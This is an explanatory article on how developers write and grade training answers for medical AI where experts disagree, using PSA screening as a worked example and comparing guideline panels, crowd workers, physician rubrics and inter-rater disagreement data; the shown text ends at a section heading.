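# Using guideline consensus methods to write training answers for AI in medicine and other expert fields

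## What is demonstration data, and why is it hard to write where experts disagree?

Demonstration data are prompts paired with written answers. Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to imitate these answers so that it learns how to answer people. For many prompts, nearly any competent writer can write a good answer. For example, *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, includes a question about whether metoprolol is a beta-blocker or an antiplatelet drug. The answer given is "Beta-blocker", and any cardiologist would write the same.

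Medicine, law and other expert fields also contain many questions that qualified people would answer differently. For these questions, the developer has to choose which answer the model should copy, or find a procedure for choosing. Medicine already has such a procedure for writing clinical practice guidelines, which are published recommendations for care that a panel agrees on, normally after reviewing the evidence. The question is whether a similar procedure would produce better training answers than individual writers do.

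### How a model gets its manner of answering

Training runs in stages. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as the stage in which the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, including raw internet text. The resulting model has learned a lot of medicine but is a poor adviser. Given a patient's question, it may well continue with a second question, because on many web pages one question follows another.

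In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, annotators (people the developer pays to write, rank or grade answers) write answers to prompts, and the developer trains the model further to reproduce them. Annotators then rank several of the model's own outputs for the same prompt. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these rankings, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

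A small group of people can steer a model this way. Yu and colleagues count about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI recruited them through crowdsourcing websites and gave them a screening test. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. It matters who is in the group because so few people have so much influence over the model.

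The objective of supervised fine-tuning fits on one line. For a prompt x and a written answer y, the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to

maximise log p_θ(y | x), summed over all demonstrations,

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, found by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive word. Nothing in the expression refers to whether y is true. A wrong dose in a demonstration pulls the model towards the wrong dose exactly as a right one would pull it towards the right one. Habits pass over in the same way: if the writers never mention side effects, the model learns to leave them out. So does confidence. Where a writer put "you should" on the strength of one small study, the model learns "you should". (This is the direction of the pull, and its size varies. A few bad answers among tens of thousands may do little, and later training can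 undo some of the damage.)

Suppose 100 doctors write training answers to the same prompt about a medical test, and 60 advise having it while 40 advise against it. Let p be the model's probability of advising the test. Training then maximizes 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.6. A model that fits these data perfectly will recommend the test to six in ten of the people who ask and advise the other four against it, each time sounding as sure as the doctor it is imitating. If the developer sets the model always to give its most likely answer, everyone gets the majority's advice, but they still don't learn that the doctors disagreed.

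Developers can also have one model write most of the demonstrations for another. Nazar describes a medical dataset, MedInstruct-52k, for which researchers used GPT-4 to expand 167 expert-curated examples into more than 52,000. The training objective is the same for these examples as for ones a doctor wrote, so the new model also learns the older model's mistakes.

Rubrics don't avoid the problem of expert disagreement. A rubric is a list of checkable criteria, often with points. A grader, usually another model, applies it to each answer and returns a score that can serve as the reward in training. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, is a well-known medical example. Rubrics don't tie the model to one writer's wording, since quite different answers can earn full marks, but somebody still has to decide whether "recommends the test" earns five points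 or loses five. Rankings have the same problem, because an annotator who believes in the test will tend to rank the answer that recommends it higher.

### A man of 58 asks about a PSA test

A healthy 58-year-old man asks a chatbot whether he should have a PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein that the prostate makes. A high level can mean cancer, but benign enlargement, an infection or recent ejaculation can also raise it. The test sometimes finds a dangerous cancer early enough to cure. It also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have caused him problems. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and treating those cancers can leave him incontinent or impotent without any benefit. The test has "confounded guideline developers for decades", according to The Cancer Letter's *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening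 guidelines* (2026).

One doctor might write this answer:

> Yes, I recommend a PSA test every two years until you are 69, because regular testing at your age prevents some deaths from prostate cancer. Before the first test, it would help to talk to your doctor about false alarms and about cancers that never need treatment. If your level is high, further tests will show whether you need a biopsy, and doctors can monitor many low-risk cancers instead of treating them.

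Another might write this:

> The test shouldn't be routine for men your age, because testing all of them would prevent only a few deaths and would lead many to have treatment they did not need, with side effects that can last for life. If you have read about those risks and still want the test, you can ask your GP for it. It is important to see your GP if you have symptoms, or if prostate, breast or ovarian cancer runs in your family.

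Both doctors' positions have expert support. The American Cancer Society (2026) now recommends PSA-based screening every two years for men of 50 to 69 at average risk, once a clinician has made sure that they understand the benefits and harms. It announced this on 12 November 2026; its 2010 guideline had left most men to decide with their doctor. In March, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the health service, recommended against screening the whole male population because it judged that doing so is likely to cause more harm than good (UK NSC, 2026).

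The two bodies do not seem to disagree much about how many lives the test saves. UK NSC's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) cites a large European trial in which screening prevented about one prostate cancer death for every 456 men invited (2.2 per 1,000) over 23 years. A systematic review, which searches for and synthesizes all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance, reported nearly the same figure in late November. According to McCrear's *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (2026), the review estimated that repeated screening starting between ages 55 and 69 results in about 2 fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 6 fewer cases of metastatic disease per 1,000 men invited, after 20 years.

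### Five reasons for two answers

Experts can disagree because the evidence is thin, they value the outcomes differently, the prompt leaves out relevant information, they work in different places, or one of them has made a mistake. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart.

In the PSA case, the evidence is thinnest for Black men. They get prostate cancer more often than other men, and the American Cancer Society advises them to have a test every year from 45. UK NSC found continuing uncertainty about whether screening them would do more good than harm. The trials cannot settle the question because they either did not report the men's ethnicity or studied mostly European men, as the urologist Prabhakar Rajan points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a systematic review and meta-analysis looking at PSA-based screening*. Asking more doctors will not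 help, because none of them has the missing data. A developer can look for every available study and make clear in the answer how little they establish, but settling the question will take more research. The researchers running TRANSFORM, a British trial, plan to send at least a tenth of their invitations to Black men and expect to share data within about three years.

When experts disagree about values, more evidence would not remove the disagreement. Yu and colleagues give the example of whether to prescribe growth hormone to a 14-year-old boy who is short but within the ordinary range, with no known cause for his height. Specialists do argue over the hormone level that counts as a deficiency, but Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from the trade-off itself. The boy may think even a possible two centimetres worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor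 or the insurer may not. Decision analysis, which medicine took up in the 1950s, deals with such cases by estimating the chance of each outcome separately from its worth to the person concerned. This suggests that a demonstration answer should set out the chances and ask what matters to the patient. If the developer wants a default recommendation anyway, the developer should at least be open about whose preferences went into it.

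The 58-year-old man faces this kind of trade-off, between a small chance of avoiding death from prostate cancer and the possible side effects of treatment. According to the UK NSC, 36–50% of men who have surgery or radiotherapy have erectile problems six years later, and 5–13% have urinary incontinence. Two men could accept all of these figures, make different choices, and both be right.

Some of the PSA dispute is about facts that nobody has yet, as well as values. The American Cancer Society emphasizes newer ways of limiting harm, such as follow-up tests before any biopsy and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a low-risk cancer and hold off treatment. UK NSC notes that more than half of the men who start on surveillance move to surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years, some of them out of anxiety. Much of the trial evidence also predates the wide use of MRI scans to decide who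 needs a biopsy, so it cannot directly show the balance of benefits and harms today, as the epidemiologist Mieke van Hemelrijck told the Science Media Centre.

The right answer also depends on facts the man did not mention. If he has a harmful variant of the gene BRCA2 and a family history of certain cancers, UK NSC would have him tested every two years until 61, so the British answer changes from "no" to "yes". If his father had prostate cancer at 60, the American interval drops from two years to one. If he calls himself "healthy" despite some trouble passing urine, he needs a diagnosis, and the advice on screening does not apply to him. Doctors who answer his question as asked must each guess at these facts, and a vote among them would partly measure their guesses. The better target behaviour (what the developer wants the model to do in a given situation) is to ask him about these facts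 or to explain how the answer depends on them.

Doctors may also give different advice because of where they work, and all of it may be sound. Lithuania is the only country that runs a national prostate screening programme, according to UK NSC's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), while Sweden offers organised testing by region and a man in Britain has to ask his GP. The British committee explicitly considers cost, using a model that values a year of life in full health at £20,000 to assess whether a programme would be worth the money. A doctor whose hospital has no MRI scanner also has reason to be warier of the test, because a high result may then lead straight to a biopsy. The writer of a demonstration can state which country or health system it assumes, and the developer can commission a separate demonstration for each.

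Finally, people get things wrong. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) originally stated, as quoted by a reader who objected, that up to 8 in 10 men who take a PSA test get a false positive. The charity agreed that the figure applies only to men whose result is raised, and reworded the article. The reader put the rate among all men tested at 6–8%. A model trained on the original sentence would have told our man to expect a false positive, when by the reader's figure his chance of one is below 10%. An error like this needs to be checked against the source and corrected, because pooling it with other people's answers only dilutes it.

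Errors can be hard to recognise. Two UK NSC documents dated 26 March 2026 give different figures for the share of cancers found by screening that pose little threat. In its account of the economic model, the committee describes about 80% as not life-threatening and says they could be left alone. In the cover sheet for the same decision, it describes 40–50% as slow-growing. The two figures may measure different things. Two careful annotators could each cite the committee, write down different numbers, and appear to disagree about prostate cancer.

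### What a guideline process adds

If a developer has only the answers, 60 "yes" and 40 "no", it can't tell which of these problems it has. In principle, it could find out by using a guideline process.

Guideline development starts from an explicit question, and the PSA case shows how much the advice depends on it. The British committee asked whether a national screening programme would do more good than harm at reasonable cost. The American Cancer Society addressed its advice to men and their clinicians, by age and level of risk. The man typing his question to an AI is asking about himself, which is closer to the American question. Cancer Research UK made a similar distinction when another reader wanted regular tests for men whose relatives had had prostate cancer. It replied that the idea might seem sensible for an individual, but that the committee's recommendations rest on evidence about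 whole populations.

The next step is to review the evidence, so that the answer does not depend on which studies one doctor remembers. The reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. GRADE is the most widely used system for this. According to McCrear, the November review found moderate-certainty evidence that repeated screening is beneficial, and low- or very-low-certainty evidence that a single invitation brings no important benefit. The writer of a demonstration can use such ratings, rather than personal style, to decide when to write "probably" and when to write "we don't know."

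A panel turns the evidence into advice, often through structured voting. The American Cancer Society's panel included clinicians, epidemiologists, biostatisticians and patient representatives, so that doctors were not the only people weighing impotence against a small chance of longer life.

The process also leaves a record. The UK NSC received 974 comments on its draft, and counted 834 respondents against it and 41 in favour. The committee still advised against general screening, but it narrowed the one group it would screen after reviewing newer evidence on risk and talking to geneticists. The draft covered men with a harmful variant of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. The final version covers only men with a BRCA2 variant who also have a family history of certain cancers. Anyone can read the papers to see what changed the committee's advice and what did not. Developers can also use the record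 to identify which demonstrations to rewrite when advice changes. For example, a demonstration that followed the American guideline in October 2026 was out of date by the middle of November.

None of this guarantees a single answer. Both bodies reviewed evidence, commissioned modelling and published their reasons, and they still disagree about the man of 58. But from those reasons a developer can see that the bodies answered different questions, that one counted the cost to a health service, and that they differ on how far surveillance limits the harm, almost none of which appears in the two doctors' answers.

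## Who writes the target answers now, and are experts better than crowds?

In 2022, OpenAI relied on about 40 general contractors for its training answers. By late 2025 it had access to nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Doctors label medical material better than crowd workers when the task needs clinical judgement, but trained crowds do about as well on other tasks. It is less clear whether doctors also write better training answers, because the comparisons below nearly all concern labels on images and text, and doctors' written answers score badly on other doctors' rubrics. Most of these projects still collect individual opinions and then average them, have a senior colleague choose between them, or drop troublesome questions.

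### Two early projects

InstructGPT and Med-PaLM are older models, but developers still use versions of both methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. None of this tested medical knowledge. None of the 19 contractors who answered a survey had a doctorate.

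The screening favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers, but it doesn't seem to have made them agree more with each other. The contractors who passed it agreed on 72.6% of rankings, while a second group, hired without it, agreed on 77.3%. OpenAI trained the reward model on all the rankings except ties, without trying to settle the remaining disagreements.

OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly more truthful one, except in "high stakes" areas such as medical advice. Contractors therefore wrote training answers to medical questions under an order of priorities that OpenAI later considered unsuitable for judging such answers.

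Google had doctors write the training answers for Med-PaLM, a medical version of its PaLM model. According to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), five clinicians in the US and UK answered randomly chosen consumer health questions. They then removed the examples they thought unsuitable, usually because they could not write an "ideal" answer, for instance when the necessary information wasn't known. Google used the remaining 40 examples to train a short prefix that the model processes before each question, and left the model itself unchanged.

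The 40 answers had a large effect. Clinicians judged that 61.9% of the original model's answers to 140 test questions agreed with the scientific consensus, against 92.9% for Med-PaLM, the same figure as for answers by other clinicians. The share of answers that left out important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%. But the share with incorrect or inappropriate content went from 16.1% to 18.7%, when the clinicians' own rate was 1.4%. The examples may have taught the model what a complete answer looks like without making it any better at avoiding mistakes. (Only one clinician rated each answer, so the figures also depend on who happened to get which.)

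The filter is a problem for questions on which doctors disagree. A clinician who thought the 58-year-old's PSA question had no ideal answer would have dropped it. If developers do this routinely, they train the model only on questions with agreed answers and give it no examples of how to handle disputed ones. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors a milder version of this rule, asking them to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear.

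### From answers to rubrics

Since then, much of the published work by doctors has gone into rubrics, including those of HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare HealthBench with their own Chinese benchmark. They report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the conversations came from language models, and some came from search queries or deliberate attempts to make models fail.

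Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available,

with anything below 0 counted as 0. One physician's view can change which of two answers wins. Suppose two answers to the PSA question both earn 14 points for explaining the benefits and harms and asking about family history, and differ only in that the first recommends regular testing. If the physician writing the rubric adds "recommends regular testing" at +6, the first answer scores 20/20 and the second 14/20, or 0.7. If the physician adds the same criterion at −6, the first answer scores 8/14, or 0.57, and the second scores 14/14.

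OpenAI checked part of HealthBench for agreement among physicians. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, describes a subset of 3,671 conversations that uses only 34 criteria, each for a behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed. The other criteria were written for individual conversations.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with shorter rubrics. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests whether rubric scores distinguish an original answer from one that contains fabricated claims. On HealthBench, the two answers received the same score less often when the rubric had more criteria. HealthBench Professional had too few criteria per question for the researchers to look for the same pattern. A short rubric is quicker for doctors to write and easier for them to agree on, but it may miss more errors.

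OpenAI set target behaviour more directly in its mental health work. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company change ChatGPT's responses to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI builds guides, which it calls taxonomies, that set out ideal and undesired behaviour in such conversations, and outside experts review its definitions and policies. Some of the clinicians wrote ideal responses, and others rated the model's responses or advised on the approach. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that nothing outside can take or insert thoughts, and suggests people to contact.

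Clinicians compared responses to hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, and found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test, the new model scored 92% for compliance with the company's guide (the taxonomy), against 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. The two results can't be compared directly because they use different comparison models. The automated test also only measures how closely the model follows the guide, so if the guide contains an error, a higher score means the model repeats that error more consistently.

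The clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. People choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time, so the clinicians still disagreed a good deal. OpenAI says the figure helps it understand where professional opinions differ, but does not explain in the post what it does with a response that divides the clinicians.

### How other projects settle conflicts

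Academic groups often give more detail about this. In one common arrangement, two people label separately and a third settles any disagreements. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked the individual facts in conclusions that a model had generated. They agreed on 64% of their judgements about factual precision in the first round. They then discussed their differences and revised the instructions, and agreed on 72% in the second round. A third doctor settled the rest. This method always produces a final label, but where the first two doctors had good reasons to disagree, that label is only the third doctor's opinion.

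The third person may also come from outside the project. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical text, had medical students, medical experts and AI researchers make the first set of judgements. It then recruited 21 general practitioners through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to adjudicate.

*WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, has four to six experts answer each question without seeing each other's answers, which at least preserves their differences. The definition of "expert" was somewhat loose, since the panel included orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training as well as gynaecologists and fertility nurses.

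Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had 141 physicians build 2,500 Chinese cases, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria. A second physician reviewed each case. In two of the three teams, including the largest, authors had up to three rounds to fix a case before it was thrown out. The teams differed in how closely they reviewed cases. The largest checked 10–30% of its cases in depth, while another reviewed the content of about 80%. Senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the remaining cases. This process is good for catching errors but less suited to questions with two defensible answers, because the reviewer can only accept the author's answer or send it back.

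### Where crowds match experts

*Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* offers the rule of thumb that crowds may do as well as experts when what they are labeling is explicit in the text, and worse when they have to infer it. For example, if a clinical note reports that erythema nodosum developed "because of" a streptococcal infection, someone who has never heard of erythema nodosum can still mark the infection as the cause.

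The clearest test of crowds against experts used skin photographs. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 crowd workers on Centaur Labs, a platform that screens people for medical knowledge. The workers looked for three kinds of fault in a public dataset of 16,577 images: pictures that did not belong, near-duplicates, and diagnoses that were clearly wrong. They received written instructions, examples, and immediate feedback on some images that experts had already judged. Gröger and colleagues weighted each worker's votes by estimated skill. Three experienced dermatologists then judged 400 samples for each kind of fault.

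The crowd agreed with the majority of the dermatologists on 96% of the samples for off-topic images and near-duplicates, but on only 67% for wrong diagnoses. Gröger and colleagues take this as support for using crowds even on complex tasks, given a good protocol. That seems generous, because the questions were yes-or-no and random guessing would match the majority about half the time. But the crowd is only partly responsible for the gap, because the dermatologists often disagreed with each other about the diagnoses too. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.91 for near-duplicates and 0.42 for wrong diagnoses. The researchers also spread their sample evenly from clear cases to doubtful ones, which would tend to lower the agreement.

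The crowd did worst where the experts were least reliable as a standard. A developer who found 67% agreement between a crowd and experts on a set of written answers would need to know how often the experts agreed among themselves before blaming the crowd.

Researchers can also compare annotators by training a model on their work. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* does this for medical images in which annotators mark out regions, and measures how much the model's regions overlap with the correct ones (the Dice score). When a project had one medical annotator, adding three non-medical annotators raised the score of one type of model by 5.8%, while adding a second medical annotator raised it by 9.2%. When the project had two medical annotators, adding two non-medical ones raised the score by 1.8%, while adding a third medical one raised it by 6.9%. The non-medical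 annotators seem to have supplied simplified labels, so expertise alone may not explain the difference. Still, adding non-experts helped much less once the project had a second expert.

Studies of text labelling are more favourable to crowds, but their evidence is weaker. In *TrialSieve*, undergraduates picked out details from reports of clinical trials. Their labels varied a lot, but no more than those of subject experts in earlier projects with simpler labelling schemes. Nobody gave the two groups the same texts and the same scheme, so *TrialSieve*'s better scheme may explain the result. For two medical text tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the researchers used a commercial annotation company because they judged that fixed categories and explicit wording made medical training unnecessary. At least four of the annotators chose the same label for 80% of the items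 in one task and 61% in the other. These figures measure how consistent the annotators were, but not whether a doctor would have agreed with them.

Some of the work on a training answer is like these tasks. For example, a trained non-doctor could check that an answer gives the same figure as its source or mentions side effects. Deciding whether a trial in European men applies to a 45-year-old Black man is a different kind of work, and the evidence here doesn't suggest that a crowd could do it.

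### Doctors' own answers score badly

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good written answer either. Inspect Evals gives OpenAI's results for physicians who wrote responses to HealthBench conversations. They scored 0.13 on average without AI and 0.31 when they could work from responses by OpenAI's September 2024 models. They scored 0.48 with responses from the April 2025 models, but those models scored 0.49 by themselves.

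Zheng and colleagues found something similar in China, where they asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of their benchmark's cases and a separate group of physicians to grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models met 40% to 52% of the criteria across the benchmark, but a model graded their answers. Most of the physicians in the pool that wrote and graded the human answers were residents, who are still in training, so senior doctors might have done better.

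Length probably explains part of this. The experts in WHBench wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same medical cases. Scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale where 1 is full marks, for every extra 1,000 characters. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but a doctor who writes three good sentences may have given the patient what they needed.

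A demonstration is supposed to contain everything the developer wants the model to do. If one doctor's answer meets a third of the criteria that other doctors think matter, a model trained to imitate it will learn to leave out a lot. Having the doctor start from a model's draft helps. The 2025 HealthBench result suggests that physicians no longer add much to the average score of a good draft, at least on that rubric, but they may still catch rare and serious errors that barely change the average.

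### Pay, time and instructions

Information about experts' pay is harder to find than information about their work. The students and medical experts in the first round of *Beyond Majority Vote* earned more than $18 an hour. For *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), three doctoral students in medicine each received 100 RMB ($14) for about an hour of judging diagnostic questions and answers. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 17 thought their pay was fair.

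Zheng and colleagues publish enough data for a rough estimate of physicians' hourly pay. A physician took about 8 hours to write an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and an independent reviewer spent another 2–4 hours on each. The 2,500 cases therefore took between 34,600 and 39,600 hours. Zheng's team put the total cost at around RMB 1.6 million, which is 40–46 RMB (about $6) an hour. They describe the cost as an order-of-magnitude figure, so the real rate could be much higher. If the estimate is anywhere near right, doctors earned less than half as much for writing reference answers as the doctoral students did for judging them.

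Other experts leave before the work is done. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* describes a project that recruited 15 clinicians over two years to read intensive-care notes and label how the writer saw the patient's condition. Ten of them quit. They had trouble completing the training required to access the records, and they found the work hard. Annotators took eight weeks on average to label 300 samples, which were meant as a pilot but became the whole dataset.

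In August 2026 the Chinese business news site Yicai published *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (roughly, "The doctors who train large models can't take any more"), based on interviews with three people who had left this kind of work. The article gives them pseudonyms and does not name their employers. Their accounts show how pressure can affect the data, but three accounts are too few to show how common such conditions are.

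Zhong Sheng, who had studied medicine but did not yet have a doctor's licence, spent three years tagging diagnoses, drugs and operations in hospital records. His daily target rose from 150 patients to about 300, and his pay fell by more than half. He said the simplest patients took two or three minutes each. At that speed, 300 would take 10 to 15 hours. A patient with a long history could take more than 20 minutes.

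Zhou Yan scored a health chatbot's conversations for a large internet company. Two people scored each conversation, argued until they agreed, and passed their opinion to a team leader. He liked the arguing, which the company encouraged. But under an unwritten rule, the team leader sent work back if people gave full marks too often, so they looked for faults in answers they thought were fine. A reward model trained on those scores would be based partly on invented complaints.

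Lin Jing, a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience, worked as an annotator, diagnosing skin conditions from single photographs. At first the annotators had no common standard. Some wrote detailed diagnoses and others only a few words, and they weren't paid for the time they spent reconciling their answers, so two or three hours of work often earned one hour's pay. When she went back some months later, the project held a training session to "unify" the doctors' approach, and the manager told them not to diagnose rare conditions. She would normally have listed rare possibilities when she had only a photograph, so as not to miss one. She guessed that the manager wanted to save the time spent arguing about them, and she turned down the job.

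If Lin's account is typical, a high agreement rate could be misleading. Annotators may agree because someone told them to leave out answers they would have argued about. Members of a guideline panel can feel the same pressure to agree, but they don't normally lose wages while they object.

### What these processes lack beside a guideline

A guideline normally comes with a published evidence search, a declaration of the panel's interests, some record of disagreement, and a date or plan for revision. The projects above vary widely in how much of this they provide.

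Evidence is the most obvious gap. The account of how the five Med-PaLM clinicians wrote their answers mentions no search for studies. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its rubrics have no formal link to the medical evidence hierarchy, and because the physicians gave no clear reasons for weighting one point above another. GAPS is a rival benchmark, so its developers had a motive to find fault, but the criticism is fair for contested questions. In the PSA example, a reader who sees "+6" can't tell whether it reflects a trial, a guideline or one doctor's habits. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by having physicians refer to existing guidelines when they write criteria. One of the general criteria they give the physicians ranks Chinese guidelines first and East Asian ones next, which makes the assumed health system explicit.

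OpenAI's post on mental health doesn't describe an evidence search or a declaration of interests by the clinicians. It gives overall agreement rates, but not which responses the clinicians disagreed on or their reasons. The company promises to keep refining its taxonomies but sets no date. The post refers readers to a separate technical document for more detail, so the work itself may have covered some of what the post omits.

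Projects usually remove disagreement between annotators before publication. OpenAI merged it into the InstructGPT reward model, the Med-PaLM clinicians dropped questions without an ideal answer, and in other projects a third doctor settles it. Gröger and colleagues, however, released every crowd worker's vote. These votes come without reasons, so they explain much less than what the UK NSC published about its PSA decision, but developers can use them to find the images people disagreed about.

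Developers could do much better at a reasonable scale, judging by the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals produced 1,536 test items with 6,411 criteria. Seven of them wrote criteria, three checked the evidence, two settled disputes and two advised. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the passage and version of its source. A language model checked for claims that the source did not support or that did not apply to the patient, and physicians reviewed the results. The physicians also matched the wording to the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different criteria. All the physicians declared their interests in the models, related products and guideline organisations, and anyone with a direct conflict over a criterion stayed out of the final decision on it.

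When a guideline changes, as the American Cancer Society's did in November, a developer with such version links could list every criterion that cites the old guideline and send those criteria back to the physicians. Zhao and colleagues designed their links for this purpose but have not yet tried them on a series of guideline revisions.

Their process still falls short of a guideline panel's. The physicians chose from a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents, mostly Chinese guidelines and consensus statements, and did not run a new systematic review for each question. All 14 contributors were clinicians, so no patient helped weigh benefits against harms. They were also writing criteria for testing models, where a mistake distorts a score, whereas a mistake in a demonstration is trained into the model.

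## How far do experts disagree, and does pooling their answers settle it?

In the largest datasets, two doctors who check the same AI answer against the same criterion disagree between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Developers usually pool the doctors' verdicts by voting, weighting or discussion. Pooling removes many chance mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the doctors share, and it can hide a real difference of opinion behind a single label.

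### Disagreement in HealthBench

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether a response meets one criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

That rate is worse than it sounds, because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in only 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians' agreement is a little under 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

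Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at what the verdicts depend on. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model of the form

verdict = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder.

The effect is positive for a lenient physician and for a criterion that most responses meet. The variance in the verdicts divides as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
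| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share is small because few physicians were much harsher or more lenient than the rest. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer would therefore do little to reduce disagreement by dismissing a few difficult annotators.

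The 81.8% includes ordinary differences between good and bad responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the response itself. The physicians may agree completely about those differences, but Borgohain and Mariathas lean towards treating the whole figure as disagreement that nobody can explain when they describe it as noise in the physicians' judgement. A rough calculation separates the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% comes from physicians differing over the same case and 40% from differences between cases.

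Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled disagreement directly and found that the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of it, and the medical specialty very little. Criteria with more value-laden wording produced slightly more disagreement. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their best model based on surface features such as length and wording would identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that an earlier team reached 78% for eye photographs in 2019. So developers can't yet use surface features to decide which answers need a panel and which need only one doctor.

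### Missing information and medical ambiguity

One thing did make a clear difference. Physicians had separately classified some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
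| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of disagreement are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. With missing information, the odds are 28 to 72, or 0.39. That is about 2.55 times the odds with no uncertainty, which are 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15. With real medical ambiguity, the odds are almost exactly the same as with no uncertainty (ratio about 1, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

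This is useful to anyone writing demonstrations, because missing information, such as the family history in the PSA example, is fairly easy to add. The gain may be modest, though, because the classification explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Medical ambiguity could still make doctors disagree, since the analysis covers only the 34 HealthBench criteria on which physicians had already strongly agreed. Most disputes about what an answer should recommend had therefore dropped out before the grading began. Two doctors who would give the man opposite advice about the test can easily agree that an answer explains the uncertainty. The ratio of 1.01 describes how well doctors apply an agreed standard when the medicine is uncertain, and gives little evidence of whether they would agree on the standard.

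The biggest limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so nearly every dispute was a one-to-one tie with no majority to examine. Two graders also miss many disputes. If the profession were split 60:40 over a response, two doctors picked at random would still agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from physicians who would have changed their verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

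### Larger panels and other tasks

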